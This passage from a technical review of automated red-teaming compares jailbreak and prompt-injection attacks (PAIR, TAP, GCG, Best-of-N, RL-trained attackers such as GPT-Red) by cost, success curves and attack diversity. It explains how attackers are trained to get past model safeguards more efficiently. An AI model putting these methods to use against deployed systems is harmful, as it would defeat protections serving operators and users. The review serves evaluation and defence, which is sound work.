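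Attacks with the same call budget can still arrange their calls differently. He et al. ran PAIR as up to 100 successive revisions, whereas Nguyen et al. split it into three short streams. The number of streams seems to have mattered so much on Vicuna that PAIR's weak result at 100 calls may be partly due to running it as a single stream. The attacker model also matters. With Mistral-7B as the attacker instead of Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR rose from 54.4% to 62.6% on JailbreakBench and Rainbow Teaming fell from 77.2% to 66.4%, narrowing the gap between them from about 23 points to about four.

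### What should count as cost?

Target calls are easy to count, but some involve much more text than others. One of the attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' study puts twenty example exchanges before the request, which makes the prompt for each call very long. In their study, He and colleagues let reasoning models generate up to 3,072 tokens (word fragments) per call and other models only 1,024. They acknowledge that a count of calls also leaves out prices and the labour of writing templates by hand.

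Counting tokens would capture these differences in length, and it suits commercial services that charge by the token. But a token from a small attacker model costs much less than one from a large target, so a combined total is a poor measure of spending unless the tester also reports each model's count. The total also doesn't show how many times the attacker queried the target.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead add up the floating-point operations (FLOPs) used by every model in the loop. They use a standard estimate that a model with P parameters needs about 2 · P · L operations to process L tokens. An attempt with a template requires one response from the target and one reading by the judge, and PAIR also requires a generation by the attacker. Each GCG step takes far more computation, because the target has to process 128 candidate prompts and calculate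 gradients.

A typical test had a target and a judge with 8 billion parameters each, a 250-token response, a 2,000-token judge input and a 100-token GCG prompt. At these sizes, a template attempt takes about 36 trillion operations and a GCG step about 246 trillion, or about seven times as many. The measured difference was similar. On the base version of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, both attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps, so their success rates at that point were equal, but GCG used 6.4 times as many operations as the template attack to succeed on half of the requests. This ratio is more trustworthy than the published totals, which are at most about a quarter of what the formula gives with these lengths.

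In this example the judge accounts for almost nine-tenths of the compute used in a template attempt, so the total depends heavily on the choice of judge. It also depends on the size of the target. Breaking half the requests with GCG took 20 times as much compute on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Part of that increase reflects the larger model's greater resistance, since GCG's success rate at ten steps fell from 99% to 73%, and part arises because each call to a larger model takes more operations.

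FLOP totals also miss any work done before the test. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) gives the extreme example of a lookup table of ready-made jailbreaks, which would count as zero FLOPs. Several real attacks start from already optimised prompts, and their totals leave out the work of optimising them.

The best way to run a single attack can depend on whether the budget is measured in target calls or computation. For a fixed number of target calls, Best-of-N does at least as well by altering the prompt anew for each call as by sampling several responses to each altered prompt, because all responses to the same altered prompt have the same chance of success. But Biroli finds that sampling several responses per altered prompt can be more computationally efficient. One likely reason is that a model can process a prompt once and then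 generate several responses to it.

### Discounting slow successes

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, reduce the credit for successes that take many steps, because each call to a deployed model gives its operator another chance to detect the attack. A failed request scores 0. A successful one scores

1 − c · (K/N)²

where K is the number of target calls after the first and N is the maximum. They set c to 0.2, so even the slowest success scores 0.8. On three older open models, the discount lowered GCG's score by 7.0 to 8.7 points and PAIR's by 3.4 to 12 points. A persuasion attack that makes a single attempt lost nothing.

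The discounted score doesn't show when PAIR succeeded. Menon and Cheng ran PAIR for all 20 iterations without stopping early, so every success got the maximum penalty. Its success rates of 17%, 31% and 60% each fell to exactly four-fifths of their original value, or 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%.

The discount also isn't comparable across attacks, because N differs between them. A PAIR success on the last of 20 iterations loses a fifth of its value, while a GCG success after 20 of 250 steps loses about 0.1%. If detection is the concern, a discount based on the operator's detection rate would be more natural. If monitoring catches each call independently with probability d, an attacker gets through k calls unnoticed with probability (1 − d)^k.

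Different readers need different units, which is a good reason to publish the whole budget curve. From the success rate at every number of target calls, a reader can calculate ATC, apply a detection rate, or look up the result for any budget within the tested range. None of these single figures is enough to recover the curve. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend reporting performance across budgets. The curve needs to come with the average attacker calls, judge calls and tokens used at each budget, the number of streams, and the stopping rule. A lab can then apply its own prices to the calls and tokens.

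### Results on recent models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, and added Fable 5.1 in a later revision. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1.

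Most of these successes came early. 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first refinement step, as did 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. PAIR's successes against Opus 4.8 were also concentrated in its first two iterations. Franco concludes that further iterations bring diminishing returns.

Franco limited TAP's tree to three levels, so the results don't show what a tenth step would add. The third step added much less than the first, but nearly half of the successes against Fable 5 came after the first step, so stopping there would have missed many failures. Franco also abandoned the PAIR tests of Fable 5.1 because they were too expensive.

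Franco's rates count successes per attempt, but an attempt with TAP is a whole search on one request, while an attempt with a fixed template or encoding is a single prompt. Each request got six of these fixed prompts. Against Opus 4.8, they succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. If all 80 successes were on different requests, the fixed prompts would have succeeded on 1.0% of requests. Adaptive search therefore succeeds at least eight times as often per request, compared with fifty times as often per attempt.

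Empty replies account for much of the difference between models. Across the TAP and persuasion attacks, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 in 56.1%. Among TAP attempts that got a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. An operator may reasonably count an empty reply as a successful defence, but anyone who wants to know how a model behaves once it answers needs the success rate among attempts that got a reply.

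Longer searches did help against Claude Haiku 5.5, a lighter Anthropic model. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested a rewriting attack called JSB, which runs six streams in parallel, scores each response on several qualities and changes strategy when a stream stalls. Its success rate on 100 requests more than doubled, from 14% at five target calls to 19% at ten and 31% at 40. TAP reached 25% at 40 calls, a difference of only six requests.

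On five older open models, by contrast, JSB's average success rate rose only from 84.4% at ten calls to 86.8% at 40.

### Why do some curves flatten?

Between ten and 40 calls, the share of requests that remained unbroken fell by about 15% on both Haiku (from 81% to 69%) and the open models (from 15.6% to 13.2%). Haiku's success curve looks steep and the open models' curve looks flat largely because the open models' success rate was already high and had little room to rise. A nearly flat curve therefore doesn't by itself mean that further search has become less productive.

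The stopping rule can also flatten a curve. JSB stops when its internal judge gives a response at least 0.7 out of 1, but a separate judge later decides whether the attack succeeded. Some searches evidently stopped too soon at this setting, because when Tan and colleagues recalculated the open-model results with a threshold of 0.8, the success rate rose from 87.8% to 90.6% and the average number of target calls from 8.9 to 13.0. A threshold of 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 calls without raising the success rate further.

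Other attacks stop producing useful new prompts. In Fair-ASR, Best-of-N gained 51 points between five and 100 calls, while PAIR gained only 25. This may be because PAIR can keep revising a bad prompt, while Best-of-N starts again with a new random variation each time. Uninformative refusals can make the problem worse. AutoDAN-Turbo, which chooses its strategies based on the target's responses, succeeded on 92% of HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B but 16% against gpt-oss-120b. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models' very uniform refusals gave it little information for choosing strategies.

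The attacker may also be too weak for the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 attacker-target pairs and reports that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Replacing the attacker can also change how attacks rank. When Tan and colleagues switched from Mixtral-8x7B to the older Vicuna-13B, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target and ten calls per request, TAP fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR from 57% to 37%, which put PAIR ahead of TAP. JSB fell only from 86% to 78%. A flat curve from a weak attacker may therefore mean that the lab needs a better attacker rather than more calls.

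Researchers don't agree on a general shape for these curves. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four types of attack by how much computation the attacker uses and fits a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. The power law from SABER has no such ceiling unless some requests can never break. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports slow polynomial growth with repeated sampling alone, and exponential growth when the attacker also injects an adversarial prompt.

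Biroli disputes that the exponential growth reflects a different law. Any finite test set has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the unbroken share falls exponentially, as it does for any single request. The same attack would seem to speed up at a large enough budget only because the test set is small. A larger set could help settle the question. It would probably contain harder requests, so if Biroli is right, the exponential phase should begin later.

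## How does reinforcement learning speed up an attacker, and what does the training cost?

Most of the attacks compared above don't improve from one request to the next. A trained attacker uses target calls to practice before the test so that it needs fewer during the test. A success rate measured after training leaves out the practice calls, so it can make an attacker seem to have used far fewer calls than it did.

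### How the attacker learns

Training changes the attacker's policy, which is the probability that it generates each possible attack. In each round, the attacker generates a group of candidate attacks (eight, for example) for one goal. The judge scores the target's response to each candidate, and that score is the candidate's reward. The program then adjusts the attacker's weights to make candidates with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

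The usual aim is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, g)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where

- g is the goal, with whatever the attacker may see of its context
- x is an attack that the policy writes for that goal
- r(x, g) is the judge's score, often 1 for a success and 0 for a failure
- E is the average over goals and attacks
- π_ref is a frozen copy of the attacker from before training
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(x|g) / π_ref(x|g)] over the attacks that the policy writes
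- β sets how much the attacker loses for drifting away from its starting model

The KL term is zero while the attacker is identical to the starting model. If the trained attacker is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a particular attack, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the reward for that attack falls by 0.23. The penalty helps keep attacks coherent and makes it harder for the attacker to drift into odd text that scores well only because of the judge's errors.

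When rewards are only 0 or 1, the best policy has an exact solution. If the starting model succeeds on a goal with probability p, the best policy succeeds with probability

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With p at 2.5%, this gives a success rate of 6.5% if β is 1 and 99.8% if β is 0.1. The solution only changes how often the model writes attacks it could already write, so a starting model with no chance of success stays at zero. Real training usually falls short of the best policy because the attacker has to find a successful attack before training can reinforce it.

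A short training run can still greatly increase an attacker's success rate. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained several small attackers against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 200 steps. Qwen2.5-14B's success rate on HarmBench rose from 33% to 79.5% with a single prompt per request, and from 60% to 91% in conversations of up to five turns. Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model that tended to refuse the attacker's role, went from 0.5% to 71% with a single prompt.

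The loss of the attacker's own refusals does not fully explain the gain. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B with its safety training removed, and it succeeded on 25.5% of the requests, compared with 33% for the original model.

### Why do rare successes make training expensive?

Against a well-defended target, almost every early attack scores 0. Researchers call such a reward sparse. Many recent attackers learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attack with the others in its group:

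A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is the reward of attack i, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. The advantage A_i determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of attack i. If one attack in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the eight target calls give the attacker no training signal.

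If p, the chance that a single attack succeeds, is 1 in 40, then 82% of groups of eight attacks contain no success, and training uses about 44 target calls for each group with at least one success. If p is 1 in 1,000, it uses about 1,000 calls. Groups in which every attack succeeds are as uninformative as groups with no success, so some waste returns once the attacker is strong. At a success rate of 90%, every attack succeeds in 43% of groups.

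In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned by its developers to resist prompt injection. With standard GRPO, the average reward stayed near zero. The attacker stopped exploring early and copied the few attacks that happened to work (mode collapse). The many failures outweighed the rare successes in each update, even though a failure gives little information about what would work. Yin and colleagues therefore multiplied the advantage of a success by up to about five while successes were rare. They also replaced the KL term with a bonus for varied output, which applied only when variety fell too low. With these changes, the average reward rose steadily.

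An attacker can get some early successes by also training on an easier target. RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker that Yin and colleagues used for comparison, trains on an undefended model alongside the defended one. This takes extra target calls, and Yin and colleagues suspect that what the attacker learns from the undefended model doesn't always work on the defended one.

A graded reward can distinguish attacks that nearly succeed from other failed attacks. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each new attack with the best one so far and estimate the probability that the new one was better. This gave failed attacks different rewards, so the attacker could learn even when every attack failed. The comparisons require cheap calls to GPT-4o-mini but no additional responses from the target, so the attacker learns more from each target call.

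Chen and colleagues' attacker has only 1.5 billion parameters and is trained afresh on each pair of user task and attack goal, with at most 260 runs of the target agent per pair. It succeeded on 58% of 949 pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best fixed template, and on 11.5% against GPT-5 nano, compared with 1.6%. If every pair had used all 260 runs, the total for each target model would have been almost 247,000, or about 450 runs per success against Gemini and 2,260 against GPT-5 nano. The real figures are lower because training on a pair stops once an attack achieves its goal without disrupting the user's task. This training is really a search for attacks on one pair, and it doesn't produce a general attacker that could reduce the runs needed for later pairs, although some of the attacks also worked on other tasks and models.

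### Which training choices matter most?

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) varied one part of an attacker's training setup at a time in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML. A small neural network picks one of five ways to change a prompt, such as lengthening or rephrasing it, and a helper model does the rewriting. The targets were four open models with one to four billion parameters.

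PPO, the standard method in this field, and DDQN, which works on a different principle, did about equally well. The reward, the episode length (how many rewrites the attacker makes before it starts over) and the number of training questions mattered more than the choice of algorithm, though the effects of reward and episode length varied by target. The table shows success rates, in percent, under two rewards. One counts only responses above a similarity threshold, and the other gives partial credit based on how closely a response resembles a harmful reference answer.

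| Target | Unmodified requests | Success-only reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8 | 32.4 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0 | 31.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3 | 63.1 | 46.4 |
| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8 | 59.2 | 49.4 |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that graded rewards and long episodes contribute most to success. Their results support this only in part. The graded reward did slightly better than the success-only reward on the two Llama models, with overlapping confidence intervals, and clearly worse on the other two models. It did better in every test in which safety filters checked both the prompt and the response. Their explanation is that graded rewards help most when successes are rare. The filter results fit this, but the results across the four models don't fit it well. Unmodified requests succeeded less often on Qwen3-4B than on Llama-3.2-3B, yet the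 success-only reward worked far better than the graded reward on Qwen.

Longer episodes helped on the Llama models, hurt on Qwen and made almost no difference on Tiny-aya. For all four targets, training on 20 questions worked better than training on five or 520. Five questions are probably too few to learn anything general, and with 520 the attacker may not have trained enough on each. Doubling the number of rewriting operations from five to ten also reduced success, perhaps because the attacker had more options to explore with the same amount of training.

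The study counts a response as a success if it is similar enough to a reference answer and contains no refusal phrase. The reference answers came from an older model without safety training, and some may be refusals. The finding that the setup matters more than the algorithm is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from small target models and a crude measure of success.

### Can an attacker handle goals it never trained on?

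If an attacker works only on the goals it was trained on, a lab has to pay for new training whenever it has a new concern. In April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to avoid this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They trained Qwen3-8B mainly to elicit offensive content such as insults, slurs and threats, then tested it on goals outside its training, mostly about code, such as malware and references to software packages that don't exist.

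A larger model turns a short description of each goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a list of yes-or-no questions for the judge. The attacker gets one example and one disguise at a time and uses them to write an attack. Its reward is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, and −0.2 for output that contains no readable attack. Training also applies a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001).

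The attacker's success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on the goals used in training. On unseen goals it rose from 20.9% to 29.4%, and a version trained against a different target reached 37.8%. The skill therefore transfers, but with a much smaller gain. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because a language model judged the training goals and fixed detection rules judged the unseen ones. On some unseen goals, both the original and the trained attacker scored zero because their instructions no longer matched the detection rules. On some others, success peaked early in training and then fell, which suggests that the attacker had begun to specialise in its training goals. All the results come from single training runs.

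The training didn't raise diversity. On average, successful attacks from the original model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained versions.

A poor reward can waste the training. In an earlier experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker on one goal at a time and used the detection rule itself as the reward. The rule for malware counted any code as a success, so the attacker learned to ask for a vaguely described security script. Its measured success rate could therefore rise without any new evidence that the target would write malware. The researchers found few such cases after switching to many goals and giving the judge written questions.

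### When does training pay for itself?

The cost of training is fixed, while the cost per success applies to every failure that the lab finds afterwards. Suppose training takes T target calls and reduces the calls per success from c₀ to c₁. It has paid for itself after

S = T / (c₀ − c₁)

successes. If training takes 500,000 calls and the calls per success fall from 40 to 4, each success saves 36 calls, and the training pays off after about 13,900 successes. By then, both routes have used about 556,000 calls. A lab that wants 1,000 failures would need 40,000 calls without training and 504,000 with it.

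Two of the studies above report enough detail to estimate this for real attackers. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their best version on 36,220 prompts, with five attacks per prompt and three passes through the data, which takes about 543,300 target calls. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained for 200 steps, with a group of eight attacks per request. If each step covered four requests, as their stated batch size suggests, training took 6,400 calls. When each attack takes one call, the average number of calls per success is 1 divided by the success rate.

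| Attacker and test | Training calls | Success before | Success after | Calls saved per success | Break-even (successes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and colleagues, trained goals | 543,300 | 33.9% | 85.0% | 1.8 | 306,000 |
| Padmakumar and colleagues, unseen goals | 543,300 | 20.9% | 29.4% | 1.4 | 392,000 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 6,400 | 33.0% | 79.5% | 1.8 | 3,600 |
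| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 6,400 | 0.5% | 71.0% | 199 | 32 |

An attacker that already succeeds a third of the time needs only three calls per success, so training can save at most two. In the last row, training breaks even after 32 successes because the comparison is with the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely succeeded. A lab without a trained attacker would use something like the untrained Qwen2.5-14B, which succeeded on 33% of the same requests. Compared with that model, the trained Qwen3.5-9B saves only 1.6 calls per success and breaks even after about 3,900 successes.

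An untrained attacker with a success rate of p needs about 1/p calls per success, so training can save more calls on hard targets. Training on them also takes more calls. When p is small, finding a group with at least one success takes about 1/p calls, so if the attacker needs M such groups, training takes at most about M/p calls. Each later success saves nearly 1/p calls, so training has saved as many calls as it used after at most about M later successes, however small p is. The true number should be lower, because p rises as the attacker learns.

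The rule also doesn't count successes during training. If the success rate in the first example averages 10% over the 500,000 training calls, training produces 50,000 successes, while the untrained attacker would have found 12,500 with the same number of calls. The training successes are useful only if the lab trained against the model it wants to test, and many may be near-copies of one another.

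Besides calls to the target, training takes processor time to update the attacker's weights, which an untrained attacker doesn't need. Padmakumar and colleagues used two servers with eight H100 processors each for about 15 hours per pass, so three passes took roughly 720 processor-hours. They also made many training runs to compare settings, and a lab that has to find good settings for itself would need processor time for those runs too.

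### What happens when the target changes?

The break-even rule holds only if the target stays the same. Suppose the lab in the first example has found 5,000 successes, and so recovered 180,000 of its 500,000 training calls. An update then makes the target more resistant to the trained attacker, which now needs 30 calls per success, while the untrained attacker still needs 40. The lab would need another 32,000 successes to recover the remaining 320,000 calls.

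The lab could also retrain the attacker. If 50,000 more calls would bring it back to four calls per success, retraining would save 26 calls per success and make up for those 50,000 calls after about 1,900 successes. The 320,000 calls have already been made, so they shouldn't affect the decision.

A trained attacker can remain effective against a new model, but it becomes less effective when the target is trained to resist it. The multi-turn attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1 succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests against that model and on 82% to 89% against three open models it had not trained on. None of those three had been trained to resist it. In another experiment, attacker and target trained in alternation, ten steps at a time, and the attacker's reward fell as the target improved. The target, Qwen2.5-7B, failed on 18.8% of HarmBench requests before this training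 and 4.7% after.

That target improved less against other kinds of attack. Its failure rate on a set of jailbreaks that people had collected online fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because the attacker had settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Updating a target on one attacker's successes can therefore make that attacker much less useful while leaving many other weaknesses in place.

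### GPT-Red

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models train by competing with each other. OpenAI describes each round as follows:

1. The program picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of several defending models.
2. It picks a harmful goal and a place where the attacker may insert text, usually the output of one tool.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one.
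4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by exceeding a length limit. A rejected attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack into the defender's task and lets the defender continue.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.
7. The program updates both models.

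The trial runs in the third step don't count towards the reward, but each one calls the defender, so a round can take many calls and produce only one scored attack. Trying drafts first makes the final attack more likely to succeed, which should make the reward less sparse.

Training only the attacker gave worse results, and OpenAI found that such attackers did well mainly against the defender they had practised on. Self-play with a single defender often led to a narrow set of attacks, so OpenAI added many defenders with different strengths. In a test with nine frozen defenders, successful attacks on one didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. For the full run, GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights and practised against OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5.

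In OpenAI's replica of a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red had a success rate of 84%, against 13% for human testers. GPT-Red had not trained on the competition's scenarios or goals. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the difference. GPT-5.5 with ordinary prompting did about as well as the humans when it had to write one attack without trying it first. With access to the target it did much better, though still not as well as GPT-Red. OpenAI notes that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

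The evidence for better efficiency comes from ten data-theft tasks against Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 each went through the tasks three times and could carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks for the same number of attacker tokens, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5, so the comparison tests the effect of the extra training fairly directly, though on only ten tasks. GPT-Red also did better in the competition scenarios for the same number of trials on the target.

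The break-even rule assumes that the untrained attacker would eventually find the same failures as the trained one by making more calls. If the untrained attacker can't solve the hard tasks with any number of calls, the rule understates the advantage of training.

OpenAI used GPT-Red mainly to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, rather than to find failures. It trained the model on the weaker half of the attacks and kept the stronger half for tests. GPT-5.1 resisted one family of attacks, which imitate the target's own reasoning, 5.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 resisted them 95.9% of the time. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. This is a share of attempts, while the 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, but the drop is clearly large. OpenAI also reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections work on GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate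 that applies to this one attacker.

GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, after a manual check overturned one apparent success. The improvement therefore extends beyond GPT-Red's attacks, although people wrote the competition attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't adapt them to it. GPT-Red's success rate is below 4%, so it needs more than 25 attempts per success on average, and each attempt can include several trials. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions, so it will have to pay for training again.

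OpenAI hasn't disclosed the price of GPT-Red's initial training, or how many target calls, arithmetic operations or processor-hours it took. It says only that the compute was roughly similar to what it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, and calls this the largest published safety run of its kind. It also doesn't give the cost of the weaker predecessors it trained over the previous six months, whose attacks it used to train earlier GPT-5 models. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can calculate a break-even point for GPT-Red. Even complete figures would mainly show the cost of training an attacker for prompt injection, because GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and attacks that use images.

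## Why do trained attackers repeat themselves, and what does variety cost?

The break-even calculations for trained attackers count every success equally, including near-copies of earlier ones. This makes training look more useful than it is, because attackers trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tend to repeat a few inputs that work, a problem called mode collapse. Several methods keep an attacker searching, but most of them reduce its successes, require more computation, or both.

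### How a 90% strategy crowds out a 30% one

Suppose an attacker has two strategies. Strategy A succeeds on 90% of attempts. Strategy B succeeds on only 30%, but it exposes a different failure. If the attacker uses A with probability q, its expected success rate is

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

Expected reward is highest when q is 1, so an attacker that maximises it never uses B. The formula doesn't account for whether a failure is new, so the hundredth success with A gets the same reward as the first success with B.

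Continuing to use B occasionally would reduce the number of successes only slightly. With q at 1, 100 attempts produce 90 successes on average, all of them the same failure. With q at 0.9, they produce 84 on average and have a 95% chance of exposing B's failure at least once.

The collapse is also hard to reverse, because training can only reinforce attacks that the attacker tries. Once q reaches 0.99, about 92% of groups of eight attempts don't include B.

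The KL penalty, which keeps the attacker close to its starting model, only partly helps. If the starting model uses A and B equally often, the best policy uses A e^(0.6/β) times as often as B, where β is the penalty's weight. With β at 1, B makes up 35% of attempts and the overall success rate is 69%. With β at 0.1, B makes up only 0.25%.

Trained attackers repeated themselves even in early work. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, and it converged on variants of one question. A heavier KL penalty made the attacks more varied. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) also reports that a heavier penalty increased variety, but it made the attacks less effective, and no penalty weight they tried gave both variety and success. Newer attackers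 still repeat themselves. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) prints six sample attacks from an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, and the six contain only two wordings of the same question.

### Novelty bonuses

Hong and colleagues give the attacker extra reward for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. They maximise

E[R(y) − β · KL − λ_E · log π(x) + Σ λ_i · B_i(x)]

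where

- R(y) is the judge's score for the target's response y
- −log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which is larger for attacks that the attacker was unlikely to write
- B_i(x) are novelty bonuses, which are larger for attacks unlike the earlier ones
- λ_E and λ_i set the weight of each bonus

One novelty bonus measures overlap in short word sequences, and the other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Both use a record of everything the attacker has tried, so it receives a smaller reward each time it repeats an attack. The entropy bonus, by contrast, only makes the attacker's output more random.

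In the two-strategy example, the attacker earns a higher total reward by switching to B once B's weighted novelty bonus exceeds A's by more than 0.6. But a new attack that never works also earns a higher total reward than A if its weighted bonus exceeds A's by more than 0.9. The weights therefore need tuning, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

In the paper's own tests, the bonuses increased variety without reducing success. A version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters found 196 inputs that drew responses a classifier rated as toxic from Llama 2 7B, a chat model that had scored 0% on an earlier toxicity test. Some of these successes look like classifier mistakes. The four examples in the paper are innocuous questions with odd, dismissive answers, including one that says college football isn't a real activity.

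Later studies got worse results from novelty bonuses. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used a different judge and found no working attacks with this method against the same Llama model or against Google's Gemma 2B. In the tests reported in *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026), adding a novelty bonus cut the success rate from 91.7% to 36.8% and raised the number of distinct groups of attacks only from three to four. When working attacks are rare, the attacker may get almost all its reward from the novelty bonus, so it learns to vary its attacks without learning to make them work.

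### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) changes the aim of training. Instead of maximising the average reward, the attacker learns to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(x) = R(x) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. In the two-strategy example, the attacker would use A on 75% of attempts and B on 25%, for an overall success rate of 75%. Training reduces the loss

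(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

which is zero for every attack once the probabilities are right. Since nobody can add up the rewards of all possible attacks, the program has to learn an estimate of Z along with the policy.

A GFlowNet can still repeat a few attacks if its reward favours high scores too strongly. Lee and colleagues in effect raise the judge's score to the power 1/β, then multiply it by a term that favours natural language. If the judge scores prompt A at 0.9 and an equally natural prompt B at 0.3, the attacker uses A three times as often as B when β is 1, but about 59,000 times as often when β is 0.1. In their tests, changing β mostly increased either variety or success and reduced the other.

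Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. During training, the program saves every attack that scores above set thresholds. It then returns the attacker to its starting weights and trains it to imitate the saved attacks, counting each one equally. With Gemma 2B as the target, this raised the success rate from 11.6% to 85.2%.

A REINFORCE attacker succeeded 98.5% of the time on that target, so variety lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points. But the varied attacks were far more useful against other models. They succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on ten other models, while the REINFORCE attacks succeeded 91% of the time on one of them and never on the other nine.

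The GFlowNet also trained faster. Against Llama 2, its two stages took about 44 hours in total, compared with 103 for the novelty-bonus attacker and 127 for REINFORCE. One likely reason is that about half of the GFlowNet's training examples are stored attacks with known scores, which need no new responses from the target.

Kwon and colleagues argue that estimating Z makes training unstable. Their method compares two attacks at a time, so Z cancels out:

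[log(π(x₁) / π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁) / R(x₂))]²

It ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, because such small differences may be noise. It also gives no reward to attacks that contain very improbable words, since the judge sometimes gave gibberish a partial score.

They had each attacker write 1,024 attacks against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and grouped the successful ones by similarity of meaning. The last column is 1,024 divided by the number of groups.

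| Attacker | Success rate | Groups | Attacks written per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | 341 |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 36.8% | 4 | 256 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 58 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 | 31 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 14 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 8 |

Jailbreak-R1 succeeded far less often than PPO, but its successes fell into 25 times as many groups. It had only about 75 successes, and nearly every one was in a group of its own. Comparisons with Jailbreak-R1 are only rough, because it is a much larger model than the others and had not trained on this target. Rainbow Teaming, which keeps an archive of attacks sorted by style and topic, came between PPO and Jailbreak-R1.

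Stable-GFlowNet found over seven times as many groups as the ordinary GFlowNet, with a success rate about one point lower. The largest gain came from replacing the usual penalty for unnatural text with the rule against improbable words, which raised an ordinary GFlowNet from 14 groups to 67. Comparing attacks in pairs raised this to 108, and ignoring small reward differences raised it to 121.

Stable-GFlowNet's advantage was smaller on models it had not trained against. It found 35 groups on Gemma 3 4B and Rainbow Teaming found 31, a difference well within the variation between runs.

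### Choosing the goal before the attack

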